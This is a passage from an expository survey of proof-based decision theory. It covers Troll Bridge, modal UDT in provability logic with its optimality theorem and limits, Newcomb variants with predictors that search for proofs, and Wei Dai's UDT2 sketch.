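*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier problem of the same kind, without the story. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other action yields 5. The problem was meant as a counterexample to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length could help to identify genuine logical counterfactuals.

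Demski objects to the agent's reasoning, not to its refusal to cross. A proof-based agent can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Demski thinks it should therefore be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It reasons as though its choice could make PA inconsistent. He compares this with the smoking lesion problem, where an evidential agent avoids a harmless action because the action would be a sign of something bad.

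### The version with probabilities

The agent's mistake is clearer when it can weigh risks. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to everything provable, maximises expected utility, and follows a version of the chicken rule by taking any action to which it assigns probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Its expected utility for crossing is then −10, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, so it never crosses. The size of the loss hardly matters. If being blown up yielded only −0.000001 and a safe crossing still yielded 10, the agent would still refuse, because it assigns no probability to a safe crossing.

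Making the agent less certain about its own behaviour doesn't reliably help. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can assign a probability to going right, but it expects to be malfunctioning if it goes right, so it may keep going left for a bad reason.

A stronger remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it gets some evidence about actions it would normally avoid. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that use probabilities. But an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The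 interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would not hire an agent that steals habitually.

Random trials don't solve Troll Bridge either, because the troll can count crossing at random as a dumb reason. Demski also claims that an agent using logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, could cross safely many times and then never cross again once it found the Löbian proof. He left out the details of that argument.

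### Is refusing correct?

Some readers thought the agent was right to refuse to cross and to expect an explosion if it crossed. On their view, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea, which would require proving that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so crossing would be a sign that the bridge was about to blow up.

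Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees a way to force checkmate by putting the queen in danger, but reasons that only bad players endanger their queens and that a bad player would bungle the rest of the attack. The player therefore rejects the winning move. Demski thought one should work out what a move leads to before treating it as evidence about the player.

He eventually conceded that a move that looks foolish can be a good reason to expect more foolish moves. But he still thought the reasoning was circular if the move looked foolish only because of the mistakes expected to follow it. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent was sensible, but the agent with probabilities seemed to him "completely wrong", because it could have crossed as a calculated risk. This second objection is stronger, because the defence of refusing to cross relies on the agent never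 acting without proof, and an agent that maximises expected utility has no such rule.

Another reader distinguished between observing the agent and being the agent. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. When deciding, the agent should ignore that inference and consider only what crossing would cause.

A further objection was that a realistic agent hasn't worked out everything that follows from its beliefs, so it could cross because it thinks there is a 99% chance of getting 10. Demski answered that the agent would give up this estimate once it found the Löbian proof. The reader pointed out that a limited search isn't the same as provability in PA, so the standard form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski thought that Critch's version of the theorem would supply the missing details, though it needs further assumptions.

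Agents need the chicken rule, or something like it, to avoid spurious proofs, but every version of Troll Bridge that Demski gives exploits some form of the rule. Dropping the rule would bring back the much more common five-and-ten failures. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski called Troll Bridge "real and concerning" but thought there were ways out. In later comments on *Troll Bridge*, he defended letting the agent learn from experience what its actions lead to, and keep those expectations even where they conflict with what it could prove. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges would then expect to cross the next one safely.

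## Modal UDT: the proof-based agent in provability logic

Five-and-ten and Troll Bridge each require a separate argument about what PA can prove, and such arguments are easy to get wrong. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2017) restated his halting-oracle agent in provability logic, a small formal language for statements about what PA proves. In this setting, a short calculation replaces those arguments. The post is dated 2017, but other researchers were already building on it in November 2014. The technique came from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which used the logic to study programs that read each other's source code.

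Benya Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire then developed much of the theory. LaVictoire also wrote a primer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes him explaining that the institute's papers often cited Löb's theorem because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

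### The box and its rules

Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) is ordinary propositional logic plus the box, □, which again means "PA proves that". With ⊤ for a true statement and ⊥ for a false one, □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Other modal logics use the box for necessity or knowledge, whose meanings philosophers dispute, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a single, unproblematic meaning.

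The axioms of GL are all the tautologies of propositional logic and every formula of these two forms:

- □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If PA proves an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion.
- □(□A → A) → □A. This is Löb's theorem.

GL has two rules of inference. One may infer B from A and A → B, and one may infer □A from a theorem A. GL does not include the axiom that whatever PA proves is true, because by Löb's theorem that axiom would make every statement provable.

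Fallenstein's 2014 post *A primer on provability logic* explains that one can use GL without memorising these rules. A formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement one can make by filling in its variables. One can therefore show that GL proves a formula by arguing about PA in plain words.

A program can decide whether GL proves any given formula, although no program can do the same for PA and every statement of arithmetic. Any formula that GL doesn't prove fails in some finite model, and the formula's length limits how large a model the program has to check. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the formula. It is much easier for formulas without variables, and the questions about modal UDT reduce to these.

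### A chain of worlds

The finite models consist of "worlds", some of which can see others. These worlds are a bookkeeping device, unrelated to world programs. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world it sees. According to *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, provability logic requires that if one world sees a second and the second sees a third, the first also sees the third, but a world need not see itself.

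For formulas without variables, a single chain is enough. World 0 sees nothing, world 1 sees world 0, world 2 sees worlds 0 and 1, and so on. One then reads off the answers as follows:

- PA proves a formula if it is true at every world on the chain.
- A formula is true of the ordinary whole numbers if it is true at every world from some point onwards.

No world is accessible from world 0, so every formula that starts with a box is true there, including □⊥. At every later world, □⊥ is false. The formula ¬□⊥ is therefore true but not provable, as Gödel's theorem requires.

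The chain is infinite, but a formula with boxes nested *d* deep never changes its truth value after world *d*. One can stop there.

### Definitions that refer to each other

If an agent acts on what it can prove about the world, and the world depends on what the agent does, the agent might have no definite action. Circular definitions can have no solution, as in "A is true exactly when A is false", or more than one, as in "A is true exactly when A is true".

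GL's fixed-point theorem gives a condition that excludes both. Suppose φ(*p*) is a formula in which every *p* is inside a box. Then there is a formula H, which doesn't contain *p*, such that

GL ⊢ H ↔ φ(H)

Any two formulas with this property are provably equivalent, and a program can compute one from φ. The same holds for several formulas that refer to each other.

The chain makes the theorem easy to see when *p* is the only variable. At world *n*, a *p* inside a box depends only on the worlds below *n*, so one can start at world 0 and work upwards, determining the value of *p* at each world from the lower ones.

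Slepnev's smallest agent is a single sentence, A, which "acts" by being true. Its definition is

A ↔ □(A → O)

where O is the outcome it wants. Suppose first that O is A itself. PA proves A → A, so A is true and the agent gets its outcome. Now let O be ¬A, so that the agent succeeds only by being false. At world 0 the box is true, so A is true. World 1 sees world 0, where A → ¬A fails, so A is false at world 1 and at every later world. A is therefore false in fact, and O is true. Nothing in the definition of A mentions how O depends on it, yet A comes out with the right truth value both times.

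### The algorithm

A modal decision problem has *m* actions, represented by variables *a*1, …, *a*m, and *n* outcomes, ranked from best to worst. The problem is a list of formulas P1, …, Pn, where Pj gives the conditions under which outcome *j* occurs. GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas is true.

A modal decision theory does the reverse, using a list of formulas T1, …, Tm to define the agent's action in terms of variables *u*1, …, *u*n for the outcomes. Again, exactly one formula must be provably true. Every *u* must also be inside a box, because the agent can only prove things about the world, whereas the world can run the agent's program. Substituting the problem's formulas into the agent's leaves every remaining variable inside a box, so the fixed-point theorem gives a unique action and outcome.

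Modal UDT is one such decision theory. Fallenstein's version is:

```
UDT:
    for each outcome j, best first:
        for each action i, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "UDT takes action i implies outcome j":
                take action i
    take the default action
```

This is almost the policy search from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Because the lists are finite, one can write the whole loop as a formula and no longer needs a halting oracle to find out what the agent does. Slepnev wrote out the case with one yes-or-no action *a* and one desirable outcome *o*, with "not *a*" as the default:

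*a* ↔ □(*a* → *o*) ∨ (□(*a* → ¬*o*) ∧ ¬□(¬*a* → *o*))

The agent does *a* if it can prove that *a* leads to *o*. It also does *a* if it can prove that *a* fails and can't prove that refraining would succeed. Slepnev's algorithm collects every action-outcome pair it can prove before choosing the best, which gives the same result as stopping at the first success.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent checks the $5 bill first. At world 0 of the chain every check succeeds, so the agent acts on the first one, "taking the $5 yields $10", and takes the $5. That implication is false at world 0, so the first check fails at every later world. The second check, "taking the $10 yields $10", succeeds at all of those worlds, so the agent takes the $10.

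If the agent tries the $10 bill first, it takes the $10 at every world, including world 0. PA can then prove that the agent won't take the $5, and therefore that taking the $5 implies any outcome. Slepnev had written that his design made such spurious implications unprovable. Fallenstein corrected him with this example. The agent either finds no spurious implications or gets the best possible outcome anyway. The algorithm has no separate chicken rule, since searching for the best outcome first has the same effect.

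### Where the observation goes

The algorithm's definition includes no input. Fallenstein's version picks one item from a list that the designer specifies. If the items are single outputs, the agent cannot respond differently to different observations, but if they are whole input-output maps, it works like UDT1.1. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Demski noted that the outcomes can be expected values, as counterfactual mugging requires, though nobody could calculate them exactly for complicated problems.

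Slepnev's version is closer to UDT1.1 from the start, because it sets several action variables at once. In one of his examples, the good outcome occurs only if *a*1 is true and *a*2 is false, and the agent chooses that pair of values as a single option. One can let each variable represent the output on one input. In Dai's copy game, *a*1 would mean "copy 1 chooses A" and *a*2 "copy 2 chooses A", with the good outcome

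(*a*1 ∧ ¬*a*2) ∨ (¬*a*1 ∧ *a*2)

The agent picks one of the two winning pairs, and each copy follows its own part of that pair. This doesn't reduce the number of options, since there are as many ways to set the variables as there are maps.

Both versions need finite lists. Demski suggested giving the agent a prior over all programs, as Dai intended for UDT1, but then there are infinitely many possible outcomes and no modal formula can enumerate them all. Such an agent would have to go back to searching for proofs within a time limit.

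### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that looks for proofs

If Omega predicts by running the agent, modal UDT takes one box, as the earlier proof-based agents do. Now suppose that Omega predicts by proof instead. It fills the opaque box if PA proves that the agent will one-box, and otherwise leaves it empty. All four combinations of choice and box are now conceivable:

| | PA proves one-boxing | PA doesn't prove it |
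|---|---|---|
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Suppose the agent searches PA as well and, for each outcome, tries one-boxing before two-boxing. At any world, the box is full if the agent one-boxes at every lower world.

| World | First check that succeeds | Choice | Opaque box | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one-boxing yields $1,001,000 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
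| 1 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | both | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | two-boxing yields $1,001,000 | both | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one-boxing yields $1,000,000 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 4 onwards | none | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

At world 1, the agent checks only world 0, where it one-boxed and got $1,000,000. "One-boxing yields $1,001,000" is therefore false there, but "two-boxing yields $1,001,000" is vacuously true, so the agent takes both boxes. It gets $1,001,000, so the second implication also holds at world 1, and the agent two-boxes again at world 2. This time the box is empty, because the agent two-boxed at world 1. By world 4, every implication has a counterexample at some lower world, and the agent takes its default action.

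Fallenstein and Soares got the same answer from software. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff had already written a program that works out how two modal agents treat each other in the prisoner's dilemma, and Fallenstein and Soares extended it to modal UDT in Haskell. They had earlier derived a different result on a whiteboard. When the program's output contradicted it, they rechecked their proof and found a mistake. Fallenstein offered no guarantee that the code was correct, but its output matches the table above.

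If PA is sound, it doesn't prove that the agent one-boxes, so Omega leaves the box empty. If PA did prove this, it could also prove that the proof exists, and therefore that the box is full. It would follow that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so the agent would take both boxes and PA would have proved something false.

Someone outside the system can follow this argument, but the agent can't use it. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that PA doesn't prove one-boxing would prove PA consistent, which PA can't do. Although Omega's search fails, an agent that reasons in PA can't prove that it fails. The agent therefore never proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, even though this is true whenever the box is empty.

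Giving the agent a stronger theory makes no difference in the problem as set up here. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent", PA+2 is PA+1 with the extra axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. On the chain, an agent that searches for proofs in PA+*n* ignores all worlds below *n*. But the stronger theory also makes the agent one-box at more of the low worlds, so the point at which Omega's search fails moves up the chain too, and the agent still takes its default.

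The strength of the theories does matter if the agent tries two-boxing first. Working up the chain again gives these results:

| Agent searches | Omega searches | Choice | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | one box | $0 |
| PA+1 | PA | both | $1,000 |
| PA+1 | PA+1 | one box | $0 |

In the first and last rows, the only implication the agent can prove is "one-boxing yields $0", so it one-boxes, whatever its default. With this order, the agent gets the $1,000 only when its theory is stronger than Omega's, as in the middle row, where it can prove that Omega's search fails.

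The agent does not get the million under any combination of theories. A program that always one-boxes, without any reasoning, does get it, because PA proves what the program will do by tracing its execution.

### The optimality theorem

A guarantee for modal UDT therefore has to exclude predictors of this kind. Fallenstein did so with a condition on the decision problem. A problem is extensional, or "fair", if the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes. It is *provably* extensional if GL proves this, so that for any two agents with actions **a** and **b** (each a list of variables),

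GL ⊢ (**a** ↔ **b**) → (P(**a**) ↔ P(**b**))

A problem always meets this condition if the agent's action never appears inside a box. Newcomb's problem meets it when Omega simulates the agent, but not when Omega searches for proofs about the agent. LaVictoire describes the provably extensional problems as "truly one-player" games, in which the world only runs the agent and the agent only proves things about the world.

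The theorem is that for every provably extensional modal decision problem there is a number N such that, for every *n* ≥ N, modal UDT searching PA+*n* gets the best outcome any agent can get in that problem.

The proof has four steps:

1. In an extensional problem, each action *i* has a fixed outcome *f*(*i*). Let φ be the statement that lists these outcomes correctly for every action.
2. φ contains no variables, so its truth value stops changing somewhere on the chain, say at world N. Since φ is true, it is true at every world from N onwards, which means that PA+N and all the stronger theories prove it.
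3. Let *j*\* be the best outcome that any action has, and *i*\* the earliest action with that outcome. From φ and the extensionality condition, PA+*n* can prove "UDT takes action *i*\* implies outcome *j*\*". The search therefore stops at this pair, if not before.
4. Suppose it stopped before, on a proof that some action *i* leads to outcome *j*. The agent would take *i*, and since PA+*n* proves only true statements, *j* would occur. But then *i* would have a better outcome than the best one, or it would be an earlier action with the same outcome as *i*\*. Both are impossible.

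Spurious proofs can't upset the fourth step, because they concern only actions that the agent rejects.

Fallenstein's first version of the theorem added φ to PA as an axiom, which amounts to telling the agent what each action leads to and makes the result seem rather trivial. A reader suggested a better comparison, and Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory, provided that UDT's theory is sound and can prove what action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. Fallenstein and Herreshoff then noticed that adding consistency axioms is enough, and that only the number of axioms depends on the problem.

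A small example shows why the agent may need axioms beyond those of PA. Action 1 gets a reward if PA is consistent, and action 2 gets it if PA is inconsistent. Everyone expects action 1 to get the reward, but PA can't prove that it does. A modal UDT agent that searches for proofs in PA and considers action 1 first ends up taking action 2 and getting nothing. An agent that searches in PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom, takes action 1.

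The theorem tests whether a different program in UDT's position would have done better. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that UDT itself makes a different comparison, considering what would follow logically if its own algorithm had a different output. The difference hardly seems to matter in extensional problems, since the outcome depends only on the action, but the two comparisons disagree about the problems that defeat modal UDT.

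### Problems built against one agent

The number N depends on the problem, and the designer can't choose one that works for all of them. A LessWrong user called drnickbone had argued informally that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, and Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem about modal decision theories. For any such theory T, the "evil" problem works like this:

1. Determine what T would do in this very problem.
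2. If the agent does the same, give it the second-best outcome.
3. If the agent does anything else, give it the best outcome.

The first step is circular, but the fixed-point theorem turns T's action into a formula B with no variables. The problem compares the agent's action with B and never puts that action inside a box, so it is provably extensional. An agent that uses T matches B and gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best one.

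This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem. In the two-action evil problem for the version of modal UDT that searches PA, that version takes action 1. PA+2 can prove that it does, and the version that searches PA+2 takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. But the PA+2 version has an evil problem of its own, which takes a still stronger theory to beat, so no single version gets the best outcome on every problem.

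One commenter discussed a similar case, in which a rival outperforms UDT by thinking longer about what UDT will do. He thought the rival won because it knew something the UDT agent didn't, and that UDT would have done as well if someone had told it the rival's decision. This explanation is persuasive for an agent with a weak theory, which can always lose to one with a stronger theory. Fallenstein gave another reason not to worry about evil problems. If T had returned a different action, B would have been different too, and the agent would still have matched it. By UDT's own way of evaluating options, an agent in its own evil problem has nothing better available.

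### When the world predicts by proof

LaVictoire's counterexample is harder to dismiss, because no increase in strength helps. There are two actions, *a* and not-*a*, and two worlds in which the agent might find itself:

- World program 1 gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent does *a*, and otherwise the bad one.
- World program 2 gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent does not-*a*, and otherwise the bad one.

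The agent knows which program it is in. An agent that always does *a* succeeds in the first program, and one that never does *a* succeeds in the second, but LaVictoire proved that no modal decision theory succeeds in both.

The proof uses only world 0 of the chain. To succeed in the first program, the agent must do *a* at every world on the chain, including world 0, and to succeed in the second it must do not-*a* at world 0. But a modal decision theory refers to its surroundings only inside boxes, and at world 0 every box is true whatever is inside it, so the agent does the same thing there in both programs.

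Giving the agent a stronger theory doesn't change this, because its boxed formulas are still all true at world 0. Giving the predictor PA+*k* doesn't help either. The predictor then ignores the worlds below *k*, but the two programs give the same outcome at each of those worlds. The agent therefore still takes the same action in both programs at world *k*, and the argument applies there.

So the failure in this example isn't specific to modal UDT, and a better search order wouldn't fix it. The optimality theorem also doesn't cover Fallenstein's three-outcome trap from the discussion of the chicken rule, because the trap's payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent. Nor does it cover games against other proof-searching agents, in which each player is part of the other's world and predicts the other by proof.

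These exclusions are awkward for a version of UDT, because Dai's theory was supposed to handle predictors that reason about an agent without running it, and a predictor that looks for proofs is about the simplest formal model of such a predictor. LaVictoire said he wasn't happy to call the agent "modal UDT" in this context, because it doesn't do what the informal version of UDT should do, but by then the name had caught on.

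## UDT2: choosing what program to become, and when

UDT1 chooses an output, UDT1.1 chooses an input-output map, and Slepnev's proof-based agent chooses the action with the best provable result. All three calculate first and then decide, and they don't choose how long to calculate. They treat "one-box" after ten steps and "one-box" after 10^200 steps as the same option. In 2010, members of a private mailing list called the decision theory workshop discussed several problems in which the time taken to decide matters. In January 2011, Dai sent the list a sketch of UDT2, a theory that takes this time into account.

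### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher, a member of the list, proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. He credited Dai and others with the prisoner's dilemmas from which he distilled it. Slepnev presented it to a wider audience in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reason about the agent's code in general terms. The agent can run the predictor, with this result:

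1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. It now regards the contents as a known fact that doesn't depend on its choice, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000.
3. The predictor has foreseen all this and left the opaque box empty.
4. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A weaker agent would stay unsure of the prediction, so it could treat the prediction as linked to its own choice, take one box and get the million.

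*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this exact with two formal theories. One is PA. The other is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. Both Omega and the agent search for proofs, and one of them has to stop at proofs of length *N*:

| Agent searches | Omega searches | Choice | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length *N* | all PA proofs | one box | $1,000,000 |
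| all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | both boxes | $1,000 |

In the top row, the agent's search must end, so PA can prove what the agent chooses by tracing the search. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does. It follows that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and the agent acts on that proof. Modal UDT never got the million from an Omega that looks for proofs, but this agent does because its search has a limit.

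In the bottom row, PA can trace Omega's search. If Omega fills the box, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes. If Omega leaves it empty, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and proves nothing better about one-boxing, so the agent again takes both. ZFC can verify this reasoning in a short proof, so Omega predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. A commenter conceded that two-boxing might be right for an agent that can't tell whether Omega's theory is consistent, but still found it worrying that PA proves "one-boxing yields $0" and doesn't prove "one-boxing yields $1,000,000".

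Several people objected to the problem itself. One reader of Slepnev's post called it self-contradictory, since the prediction supposedly responds to the agent's choice but also stays the same whatever the agent considers doing. The two programs in the bottom row have definite outputs, however, so the set-up is at least consistent. Another reader thought that a predictor should have access only to the agent's strategy, never to the procedure that selected it. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* raises a similar doubt. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem only the decision matters, whereas here the predictor succeeds only if the agent's algorithm isn't too demanding for it. In reply to a related complaint, Slepnev said that exploring what follows from assumptions is more productive than arguing about them.

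### Unintentional simulation

It is harder to call a problem unfair when the weaker party is just another player. In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two UDT1 agents. Both know that agent A must move within 10^100 computation steps and that agent B has 3^^^3, a tower of exponents more than seven trillion levels high. Suppose each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

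B tries to derive what would follow from each of its moves. It has so much time that it is likely to simulate A in the process and so prove what A does. B gets more by defecting whichever move A makes, so it defects. If A can foresee this, it defects too, and each gets 1. UDT1.1 has the same problem.

Dai called this the problem of unintentional simulation because B never decides to look at A's move, but its mathematical intuition, M, does so while working. B might do better with a less thorough M, but UDT1 optimises only the output and takes M as given. Telling M never to simulate anyone wouldn't be a good general fix, because in rock-paper-scissors an agent wants to know the other player's move.

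### Two problems about predictability

In April 2010, Nesov said he needed to represent the environment as a function of the agent's strategy. Dai doubted this was possible in general and replied with two more variants of Newcomb's problem.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, Omega has run an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 steps. It predicts one-boxing only if the simulation returned "one-box" within that time. The agent then has 10^200 steps in which to decide, with no penalty for using them. Taking more than 10^100 steps is a mistake, because the simulation will not have finished in time and Omega will have left the box empty, even if the agent later returns "one-box".

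The other variant rewards an agent for being hard to predict. Omega shows it a million boxes and lets it choose one. Omega has already spent 10^100 steps predicting the choice, using whatever shortcuts it could find, and has put $1 million in every box except the one it expects the agent to take. The agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps and no copy of Omega's code. An agent that picks by a simple rule gets nothing. To win the money, the agent needs to choose by a long calculation that Omega couldn't shorten, and it has only slightly more time than Omega had.

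In this problem, no box is better than another until one knows how the agent will choose. Dai concluded that many properties of the agent's calculation besides its final output might affect its environment. He wasn't sure that UDT1 failed on both variants for the same reason as on Drescher's problem. UDT1 seems to think for too long in both Drescher's problem and the variant with the deadline, but he acknowledged that the resemblance might be superficial.

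### The sketch of January 2011

Dai proposed two changes to UDT1. The agent should choose among the programs it could turn itself into, and it should take into account the consequences of the time it spends choosing. He thought designers would need both changes anyway, the first so that an agent can improve itself and the second so that it doesn't waste computing resources.

As before, S is the agent's program and X its input. T is a possible successor, and *t* is the time at which S turns into it. M now runs continuously, refining its estimates of unproved mathematical statements, and the agent does the following:

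1. It interrupts M at regular intervals and takes *t* to be the time at which the current interrupt will end.
2. For every program T, it asks M for the logical consequences of "S, upon input X, becomes T at time *t*".
3. It finds the T with the highest expected utility according to M's current estimates.
4. It runs that T on X and returns the result.

One of the programs on the list is equivalent to "let M run for another period and ask again". If that program has the highest expected utility, the agent goes on thinking until the next interrupt.

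One could write this in McAllister's notation as

EU_t(T) = Σ_E M_t(X, T, E) · U(E)

where M_t(X, T, E) is the probability, according to M at time *t*, that the world programs have the histories E if S becomes T at that moment. UDT1's formula has an output in place of T and no *t*. Although Dai described UDT2 as optimising the program and the time together, the agent never compares all possible times at once. At each interrupt it compares stopping now with continuing, and the value of continuing depends on what it expects to do later.

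UDT2 has more options than UDT1.1 because different programs can implement the same map. For example, "return 'one-box' at once" and "calculate for 10^150 steps, then return 'one-box'" implement the same map, so only UDT2 can choose between them. The two programs lead to different results in the variant with the deadline.

### Program K

For the prisoner's dilemma between A and B, Dai suggested that both agents turn themselves into the following program:

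Program K simulates the original agents A and B. It outputs "cooperate" if both turn into K within a certain time limit, and "defect" otherwise.

K has to recognise its own code, which quining makes possible. With the payoffs above, the results are:

| A becomes K in time | B becomes K in time | What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| yes | no | A defects | at least 1 | at most 1 |
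| no | yes | B defects | at most 1 | at least 1 |

Suppose that A becomes K and that B, with its enormous computing power, proves this. B can then easily prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K within the limit. B gets 2 if it becomes K and at most 1 otherwise, so it becomes K. Simulating A no longer leads B to defect, because A's move now depends on B's own choice.

The argument for A is weaker. A can't simulate everything B might do, and Dai said only that it "seems plausible" that A would choose K. Choosing K carries little risk, since K cooperates only if B has also become K and so is never the lone cooperator. But A must also expect B to choose exactly this program. A program with a different time limit would fail K's test even if it otherwise behaved the same way.

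Call the limit *L* steps. A may use up to *L* steps before it becomes K, and K then needs about 2*L* steps to simulate both agents. A's total allowance is 10^100 steps, so *L* can be at most about a third of that. B must also become K within *L* steps, although it could think for vastly longer. If B wants to see A's decision first, A has to decide early enough to leave B time to simulate it and respond. Dai intended B to choose K in time whether or not it had simulated A by then.

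If B were the only player that had to commit, a simpler program would be enough. *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* suggests that an agent should decide early on to think longer and then make whatever move it predicts the other player will make. If B does this and A knows it, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so A cooperates. B still uses its computing power, but it has decided beforehand how to use what it learns. B must think long enough to find this strategy but commit to it before it knows A's move. Once B has proved that A cooperates, it no longer gives any weight to the possibility that made the strategy attractive, in which A would have defected against a B that would not return its cooperation.

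### The copy game without setting the input aside

Dai thought that UDT2 could also solve the game that led him to UDT1.1, in which two numbered copies win $10 each only if they choose different letters. Unlike a UDT1.1 agent, a UDT2 agent keeps its number in view while it chooses. It turns itself into

T: return A if the input is 1, otherwise return B.

Copy 1's choice determines only its own output, which is A. To expect the $10, copy 1 must believe that copy 2 will become T too. Dai therefore assumed that M assigns a positive correlation between "S, upon input 1, becomes T" and "S, upon input 2, becomes T", and considered this reasonable.

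The assumption is about the copies' programs, so their letters can still differ. If M predicts a perfect correlation, "always return A" is worth nothing to copy 1, because copy 2 would also return A, while T is worth $10. UDT1 had no option corresponding to T, so a UDT1 agent that expected the copies' choices to match had to expect their letters to match.

However, the reverse program, "return B if the input is 1, otherwise return A", is also worth $10. If copy 1 becomes T and copy 2 becomes the reverse program, both return A and win nothing, so the copies must break the tie in the same way. UDT1.1 ensures this because its calculation doesn't use the input. In UDT2, every question the agent asks M includes the input, and a slight difference between M's estimates for "1" and for "2" could make the copies choose different programs, which Dai's assumption has to rule out.

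He still saw an advantage in not building "ignore the input until the end" into the agent, and thought UDT2 might be a better starting point for bargaining problems. Later descriptions tend to omit this difference. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski 2019) defines UDT2 as a version of UDT1.1 that chooses programs instead of maps and has a flexible amount of thinking time.

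### What Dai left open

Dai offered the procedure as "one idea" for making UDT2 precise. He didn't say how long the intervals between interrupts should be, although an agent whose first interval is too long may miss every useful deadline. There are infinitely many programs T, and an agent can't query M separately about each of them during an interrupt. M remains as unspecified as it was in 2009.

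He also did not discuss whether the successor would keep the agent's aims or its way of making decisions. T can be any program that M expects to do well. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which expected utility maximisers keep their properties over time, and considers several versions of UDT.

Dai outlined solutions only to the prisoner's dilemma and the copy game. He thought UDT2 also solved Drescher's problem and both of his own Newcomb variants, but said he would skip the details unless someone asked. A reader of the repost expressed curiosity, but the reply explained only who Drescher was.

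One can guess some of the details. In the variant with the deadline, M may calculate early on that becoming "return 'one-box'" now yields the million and that waiting puts it at risk, so the agent stops. In Drescher's problem, the agent would also have to become a one-boxing program before M calculated the prediction. The predictor would have to predict this, which requires M's early behaviour to be simple enough for a weak predictor to follow. The problem with a million boxes looks hardest, because M would have to find a calculation that Omega can't shorten, and computer scientists rarely know how to prove that no shortcut exists.

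In 2011, Dai considered UDT2 the most promising way to repair some of UDT1's faults. When he later reposted the message, he wrote that he was "not very happy with it currently" and didn't explain why.

### Racing to decide first

Demski's post gives one set of reasons for dissatisfaction. An updateless agent does well against opponents that only respond to what it does. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. An agent committed to never swerving forces such an opponent to swerve. Demski concludes that a UDT agent always prefers to have the option of moving first.

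When two such agents meet, each tries to commit before the other does. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A whole policy is harder to choose than a single action, and the race leaves less time to choose it.

UDT2 does not guarantee that A and B will agree on a program as even-handed as K. With the payoffs above, A could become a program that defects unless B becomes "always cooperate", in which case it cooperates with probability 0.6. B would get 1.2 on average by giving in and at most 1 by refusing. A would get 2.4 on average if B gave in, more than it would get under K. But B can make the same demand of A, and if both do so, both defect and get 1. K is one of many programs the agents could settle on, and Demski doubts that they can find the same one without some experience of each other.

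In the comments, a reader denied that thinking for longer could make an agent exploitable, and proposed a proof-based agent that takes the action with the highest utility it can guarantee. Another commenter asked what a human should do in a game of chicken against such an agent if it had vastly more computing power. The human should drive straight ahead, because the agent would simulate this, prove that the human won't swerve, and swerve itself. The first reader accepted that the agent would lose. One explanation was that the human assumes PA is consistent and so predicts the agent better than the agent predicts itself. The other commenter thought the agent perhaps shouldn't treat a proof about its opponent as a fixed fact it must respond to, but nobody knew how to design such an agent in general.

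### Thinking as a kind of updating

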